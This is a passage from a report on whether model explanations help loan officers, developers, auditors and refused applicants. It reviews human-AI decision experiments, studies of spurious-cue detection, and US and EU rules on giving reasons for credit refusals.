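3. If the estimate stays the same, so does the best decision, and the average profit remains £375.

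By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has all of the model's inputs. This assumption is demanding, because an ideal reasoner knows exactly how often each kind of applicant defaults and would not need a model. Real officers lack this knowledge, and they may miss things in the file. The theorem implies that an explanation of this kind contains no new facts about the applicant, so it can improve decisions only by making existing information easier to use.

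A bank can use this to check in advance whether an explanation is worth testing. Suppose the officers refuse everyone with a high loan-to-value ratio, whatever the model predicts. They lend to half of all applicants and earn an average of £325. Any explanation could add at most the remaining £50, and it could add nothing if the officers already refused only applicants with both factors. Guo and colleagues recommend first measuring people's decisions without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what people missed.

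### Two experiments re-examined

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. A LIME heatmap raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting words at random raised it by 7.

The ranges of uncertainty for the three figures overlap, so the real heatmap may have been hardly better than the random one. Random highlighting contains no information about the review, but it may have made people read more carefully or made the AI look more credible. In two experiments on fake reviews that Bansal and colleagues list, people alone were right 51% and 55% of the time, and the models about 87% and 86%. People that close to guessing do better if anything persuades them to follow such a model, so looking credible would be enough to improve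 their accuracy. Without the random heatmap for comparison, researchers would have attributed the entire gain to the explanation.

In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues on beer and book reviews, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues found that nearly all of the explanations added almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already captured. People can tell whether a review is favourable by reading it, so highlighted words added little. In this case, the method would have predicted the disappointing result before the researchers recruited anyone.

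### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue instead that an explanation leads to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If the AI's answer is only that a route to the exit exists, a person has to solve the maze to check it. If the AI also draws the route, the person can just check whether it crosses a wall. This is much faster than solving the maze, so people can accept good answers quickly and spend their effort on the bad ones. The method can work even when the AI is less accurate than its users. However, a faulty route does not prove that no correct route exists.

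Lists of important features rarely help people check a model's answer. An entry such as "High debts: +0.08" describes how the model reached its answer, but a loan officer can't use it to check whether the applicant will default. A list that matches the officer's expectations tends to confirm them, and the officer can usually explain away a list that doesn't.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five where it did, including ones on mazes and trivia questions with supporting text, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

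The pattern is striking, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the count. Fok and Weld judged which explanations were checkable after the results were known, and that judgement is partly subjective. Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed one of the five, a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, among the studies in which the AI would have done better alone.

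The factory experiment, published later, fits the theory well. A worker can compare the highlighted part of a circuit board with a picture of a sound product and see whether a component is missing. A highlighted patch on an X-ray is harder to check by eye, and the radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer mistakes. The theory also explains how a heatmap could be useful without being faithful. If the highlighted component is missing, the product is defective, whatever the network computed. Fok and Weld call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to this use of explanations.

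Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation doesn't have to be checkable to be useful, because it can also help indirectly by changing how people use other information. For example, a note that the model is often wrong about self-employed applicants doesn't verify any particular prediction, but an officer who reads it knows when to study the file more carefully. Part of this dispute comes from using different standards. Guo and colleagues ask whether people do better with an explanation than without it, whereas Fok and Weld ask whether they also do better than the model alone. The heatmaps for hotel reviews met the first standard, but Fok and Weld list the same experiment as failing the second.

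A loan officer can check the facts behind a prediction, even though nobody can check at the time of the decision whether the applicant will repay. If the explanation lists monthly debts of £600 as raising the risk, but the file shows that the applicant paid off a £400 car loan last week, the officer can correct the error. This works only if the explanation shows the values the model used and the officer takes the time to compare them with the file.

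### How closely the experiments resemble a loan officer's job

Spillner and colleagues found that people may not take that time. They asked 283 online participants to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the second step. The researchers also hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those who saw it did not follow the instruction.

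The hidden instruction was a harsh test, and the researchers admit they hid it too well. It appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. Overall, participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Their accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3% with the AI's help, and quick decisions were no less accurate than slow ones. People can evidently benefit from advice without reading the reasons. But an officer who reads explanations only after disagreeing with the model will miss cases where both make the same mistake.

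The results may not be very different for professional loan officers, even though they know more about credit and might read more carefully than people who earn a few pounds for an online task. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, and the fraud analysts did no better with explanations either. The shortness of the experiments is a more serious limit than the choice of participants. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who makes 30 decisions sees only about three of its mistakes, too few to learn what they have in common. An officer who works with the same model for a year might learn its weaknesses, or might stop looking at the explanations altogether.

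Most of the evidence also concerns older technology. The pooled experiments date from before July 2023, and the later studies of loans, fraud and student dropout used random forests, boosted trees and linear models. These results may not apply to current language models, which can write a fluent justification for a decision and answer an officer's questions about it. Such a conversation could help officers check facts, but it could also make wrong advice more convincing, particularly if the written reasons leave out what changed the model's answer, as they did in the tests on loan applications.

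A bank could run a more relevant experiment on its own loan officers. It would give them several hundred old applications with known outcomes and randomly assign each officer to work with or without explanations, and with or without feedback. The officers would record a first decision before seeing the model's advice. The bank would then report separately how often they followed correct advice and how often they overruled wrong advice. It would also weight mistakes by their cost, because one bad mortgage can lose more than several good ones earn.

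## Whether explanations serve developers, auditors and refused applicants

Developers, auditors and refused applicants don't make the lending decision, so they need different things from an explanation than a loan officer does. A developer wants to know whether the model has learned something wrong, an auditor whether the lender treats people lawfully, and an applicant why the bank refused her and what she could do about it. Developers have sometimes used explanations to find serious faults in models, mostly when they had some idea where to look. Auditors and applicants face another difficulty, because they usually get the explanation from the organisation whose decision they may want to challenge.

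### How data scientists read the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) asked six data scientists at a large technology company which problems they often had when building models. The researchers then built those problems into a task based on 1994 US census data, in which a model predicted who earned more than $50,000. For example, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, which made the predictions spike at that age.

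Of eleven other data scientists, six examined an additive model with a curve for each feature, and five examined SHAP charts for a boosted-tree model. The researchers asked about each problem indirectly and counted participants as noticing it if they showed any confusion or suspicion.

| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit predictions today | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
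| Missing ages filled in as 38 | 4 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike at 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart was faithful to the model and showed the fault plainly, but this participant took the spike as a fact about income.

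Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts whose feature names had been rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two thirds considered the model ready to deploy. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in a chart explaining one prediction measured, and about half misunderstood them completely. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Participants given the additive model read their charts more accurately than those given SHAP.

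Neither part of the study included people working without a tool, so the results don't show whether the charts helped or harmed. The survey participants also couldn't explore the data themselves, as a developer normally would.

Researchers make a similar mistake in published work. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. About 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the world, such as which smartphone features customers prefer, although these explanations describe only the model. In simulations where the true effects were known, the explanations often gave the right direction and ranking of effects on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well. Correlated features were the main cause. Wang and colleagues suggest training several equally accurate models and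 checking whether their explanations agree. Like Oh and Jin, they would use explanations only to propose hypotheses.

### Looking for a false cue

A model can predict well by using a cue that has nothing to do with the task. For example, one model for detecting hip fractures relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal such cues to a developer who doesn't know about them.

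They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they added a cue to the training images of one class only: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes. If the model then moved more than 85% of those images to the cue's class, they counted it as relying on the cue. They compared these models with normal ones, which moved less than 10%.

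The table shows how closely plain gradient maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 would be a perfect match, and two unrelated images score close to 0.

| | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Model that ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it, so a developer could easily raise a false alarm. Adding or removing the tag and rerunning the model is a better test, and the researchers used it to establish which models relied on the tag. None of the explanation methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

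Maps of images without the tag also differed between the two kinds of model, but nothing in them indicated a missing tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures such differences and argues that some methods may be effective at detecting unknown cues. But a developer usually has no clean model to compare with the suspect one.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models that relied on a false cue, the median ratings were:

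| Explanation shown | No warning about false cues | Warned about possible false cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Map of important pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations without a warning made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. A warning without an explanation left the median unchanged. Only people who had both a warning and the concept method rejected the faulty model. That method works only if somebody has already named the false cue as a concept to test.

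The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its demonstration added a small white square to the top-left corner of every training picture of a car, and the model learned to use it. On pictures without the square, the strongest point of the Grad-CAM map was still in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain saliency map. A developer who repeatedly saw an empty corner highlighted would have good reason to investigate. But this was one small example, and the cue always appeared in the same place.

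Cues that appear in only a few images are harder to find by looking at saliency maps one at a time. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combined the maps of many images and detected cues present in only a small fraction of them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) likewise replaced inspection by eye with an automated search for image regions linked to a sensitive attribute.

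### Two faults that explanations exposed

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, give two clear examples of explanations exposing a fault. The first is a COVID-19 classifier that they trained on 2,597 chest X-rays from an older collection and 535 from a newer one. Its balanced accuracy was 88.6%, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19 in the newer collection, while classifying every X-ray from the older one correctly.

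The classifier used image features from a model that other researchers had trained on a large set of X-rays. Kauffmann and colleagues computed which parts of two images made this model treat them as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 patients, the explanation pointed to text printed on the X-rays. Comparing error rates between the two collections would also have revealed a problem, but only to someone who knew where each image came from. The explanation could be computed without that information, and it also suggested the cause.

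Their second example was a detector that looked for manufacturing defects by comparing pictures of products with pictures of sound ones. The explanation showed that it relied mostly on the actual defect, but also on very fine detail in the background. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore switched to a smoother way of resizing the pictures, which removes such detail. Although this improved the pictures, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, which confirmed the suspicion raised by the explanation.

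### Explanations from the company under audit

Kauffmann and colleagues had good reason to want accurate explanations of their own models. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call this a cooperative context. They call a loan refusal adversarial because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank has an incentive to choose an explanation that makes a challenge difficult.

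The bank can influence an explanation without falsifying anything because, as Bordt and colleagues point out, it chooses the explanation method, the method's settings, the comparison data and the exact form of the model. They used four methods to explain one prediction from a model with 12 features. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first feature, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the largest share to the ninth. There is no single correct way to divide a complicated model's prediction among its features, so the bank could defend either answer and choose whichever leaves out a feature that might interest a court.

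People often trust an expert's reasons because they deal with the expert repeatedly and can notice when the reasons are bad. Bordt and colleagues argue that this safeguard is missing when an applicant receives one explanation from a bank and never deals with it again. The argument is weaker for auditors and regulators, who may examine the same bank for years and can penalise it, but it still applies if they see only the explanations the bank chooses to give them.

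An auditor could collect explanations from many applicants and look for contradictions. If the bank tells one applicant that a high income always secures approval for people like her, it should not refuse a similar applicant with a high income. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proves that such checks can require an enormous number of cases when the model has many features and each explanation covers only a small neighbourhood.

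If each explanation covers only applicants in the same quartile on all ten features, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible groups. If 10,000 applicants were equally likely to fall into any group, only about 1% would share a group with anyone else, and the auditor would have no second case to compare for the other 99%.

Cryptography can prevent the bank from inventing explanations. In *ExpProof* (2025), the bank first commits to a model, which it cannot change later. With each explanation, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the explanation came from the committed model without revealing the model. *ExpProof* implements this for versions of LIME on neural networks and random forests. The proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly, but not that LIME, with those settings, answers the auditor's question.

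What the auditor can check therefore depends on what the bank provides:

| The bank provides | The auditor can check | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions and their explanations | Whether explanations contradict one another | Whether they describe the model |
| Its method, settings and comparison data, fixed in advance | Whether it followed its own procedure | Whether it chose that procedure to hide something |
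| A cryptographic proof with each explanation | Whether the explanation came from the committed model | Whether the method suits the question |
| The ability to run the model on any file | Whether a particular feature changes decisions | Effects the auditor didn't think to test |
| A readable model | How each feature affects the score | Whether the borrower's data are correct |

Bordt and colleagues conclude that auditors would usually do better to test the decisions than the explanations. An auditor who can run the model can do this directly, but she should also rerun some past applications to check that the model she received made the original decisions. Bordt and colleagues add that if society is unwilling to give companies any discretion over such explanations, the only solution is to forbid black boxes for these decisions.

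### What a US refusal notice must contain

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 entitles applicants who are refused credit to the reasons, and Regulation B sets out the details. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them.

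The lender's reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. According to the official interpretation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. If a factor was a principal reason, the lender must name it even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, but doesn't have to explain how or why it counted against her. For example, the notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

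The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, said in a 2022 circular that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. The bureau added that post-hoc explanations are approximations, and that a lender must be able to validate them. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from its sample form if that reason doesn't reflect the actual one.

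These circulars are guidance, which the bureau can withdraw without changing the law. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice, so anyone relying on either circular should check whether it is still in effect. Withdrawing a circular would not remove the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B.

### The same notice from two models

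Suppose an applicant wants to borrow 95% of a property's value, has missed a payment in the past year, and spends 45% of her income on debts. Bank 1 uses the toy scorecard from the beginning of this report, which gives 3 points for a missed payment, 2 for a loan above 90% of the property's value, and 1 for spending more than 40% of income on debts. She scores 6, and the bank refuses anyone with 4 points or more.

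Bank 2 uses a black box that predicts these risks and refuses anyone above 0.22:

| | Neither large loan nor high debts | Large loan only | High debts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Missed payment | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Her predicted risk is 0.40. If one applicant in five has missed a payment, half have a large loan, half have high debts, and the three features are independent, the average prediction is 0.135. SHAP divides the remaining 0.265 among her three problems.

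| Reason, in order | Bank 1: points | Bank 1: decision without this problem | Bank 2: SHAP value | Bank 2: decision without this problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 3 | Approve (3 points) | 0.133 | Refuse (0.25) |
| Large loan | 2 | Refuse (4 points) | 0.081 | Approve (0.20) |
| High debts | 1 | Refuse (5 points) | 0.051 | Refuse (0.30) |

Both banks could send the applicant the same notice, listing the same three reasons in the same order. But a larger deposit alone would get her approved at Bank 2 and not at Bank 1. If she had Bank 1's scorecard, she could work out that she needs both a smaller loan and lower debts, unless she waits until the missed payment is more than a year old. She could not learn from Bank 2's SHAP values that a larger deposit is enough, even if the bank printed them in the notice.

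Regulation B also allows a lender to compare her with applicants who only just passed. At Bank 2, these are people with a missed payment and a small loan, whose risk is 0.20. Compared with them, SHAP gives 0.175 to the large loan, 0.025 to high debts and nothing to the missed payment. The loan moves to the top of the notice and the missed payment disappears, even though the model and the applicant haven't changed. This notice would be more useful to her because it starts with the one change that would get her approved. At Bank 1, the reasons are in the same order under either comparison.

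Retraining the model can change the order too, as Caraker and colleagues found with their simulated refusals.

### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". One recital, an explanatory passage without the full force of law, also mentions a right to an explanation. Lawyers disputed for years whether this right existed, and Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

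On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on refused applicants' right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer's credit too poor. The Court held that such a person can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation is not enough.

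The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. This information would distinguish Bank 1 from Bank 2, which a US notice does not have to do.

Companies often object that their models are trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exempt all trade secrets from disclosure. This review also makes explanations easier to check, because an official can see material that the applicant cannot.

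Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that organisations base on high-risk systems and that significantly affect a person in a way the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the final decision based on the system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

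The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. On 27 July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The December 2027 date applies to credit scoring.

Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, so an applicant could argue that her right to an explanation already exists. A bank could reply that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for those systems don't yet apply. Until a court or the EU's legislators settle this, a refused borrower has a firmer claim under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

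### How legal experts judged the explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked GDPR experts to judge common explanations of a refused loan. They contacted about 30 people, received nine completed questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts took the role of a bank's legal consultant. The model was a random forest trained on German credit records and was 81.5% accurate.

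Everyone saw a global SHAP chart and two of three explanations of the individual decision: a local SHAP chart, counterfactuals from the program DiCE, and a pair of rules from the program LORE. One LORE rule described why the bank had refused, and the other described what would have led to approval.

| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Did it help them understand the decision? | Would it let the customer contest the decision? |
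|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | Little or not at all for some | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Mostly, with questions remaining | Evenly divided |
| DiCE counterfactuals | 6 | Yes, with questions remaining | Yes, by a small majority |
| LORE rules | 4 | Opinions ranged from not at all to very well | Divided between no and unsure |

The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Several wanted plain text instead of charts. Even the counterfactuals did not help them judge whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert thought counterfactuals would please a customer, who could learn how to improve her creditworthiness, but could hardly imagine how an individual would assess the risk of discrimination. This is a fair objection to any explanation of a single decision, because detecting discrimination usually requires comparing many decisions.

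Each expert judged one case in which the model had correctly predicted a high risk and one in which it had been wrong. Their answers hardly differed between the two cases, which suggests that the explanations did not make the mistaken refusal look more suspicious. Most experts saw no conflict of interest between the bank and the customer, although one saw conflicts "in many dimensions". The majority view doesn't refute Bordt and colleagues, because State and colleagues assumed that the bank gave its explanations voluntarily and honestly.

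Nine experts are too few to rank the methods, and none of them was a refused applicant. The mild preference for counterfactuals fits the Court's suggestion, but in practice people use SHAP more. State and colleagues report that by February 2024, people had downloaded the main SHAP package 193 million times and DiCE, a package for generating counterfactuals, 1.5 million times.

### Whether applicants can act on what they are told

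An applicant can act on an explanation only if she understands it, and developers are often poor at writing for the public. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and Tjaden, 2025) reports two experiments in which 194 developers designed explanations for a tool that screens people for diabetic eye disease. The developers repeatedly produced explanations that were technically flawed, hard to interpret or full of medical jargon. Their most common fault was writing for other developers. The paper concludes that even an enforced policy on explanations would not be enough without training and better tools. A bank that has its modelling team write refusal notices should expect similar problems.

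There is little evidence on what refused applicants do after they receive an explanation. State and colleagues cite a 2021 survey which found that researchers had tested only 21% of counterfactual methods on people. Most of those tests can't show whether the advice works, because that would require following refused applicants until they reapply. Until someone does this, the claim that counterfactuals help borrowers obtain credit rests on how the method works and on the opinions of people who have not just been refused a loan.

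Good advice can also go out of date. Bank 2's applicant might spend a year saving for a larger deposit and then find that the bank has replaced its model or lowered its limit. The bank could avoid this by putting an expiry date on its advice and promising to honour it until then, as long as nothing else in her file gets worse.

An applicant's course of action is clearest when the reason for refusal is based on a mistake. Chen and Storchan note that US law gives people a right to dispute incorrect data in their credit reports. If a notice wrongly lists a payment as missed, the applicant can ask for a correction without knowing anything about the model. A more specific reason makes such an error easier to spot.

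Accurate data don't always settle a complaint. Chen and Storchan describe New York's investigation of the Apple Card, which followed allegations that the issuer had treated wives worse than their husbands. The state's financial regulator found that differences between the spouses' credit reports fully explained the different treatment, and that the issuer had not broken fair-lending law. It also said that the laws on credit scoring and discrimination needed strengthening. A wife in this position could receive a true and specific reason, such as a short credit history, and still reasonably object to a system that left her with a short history.
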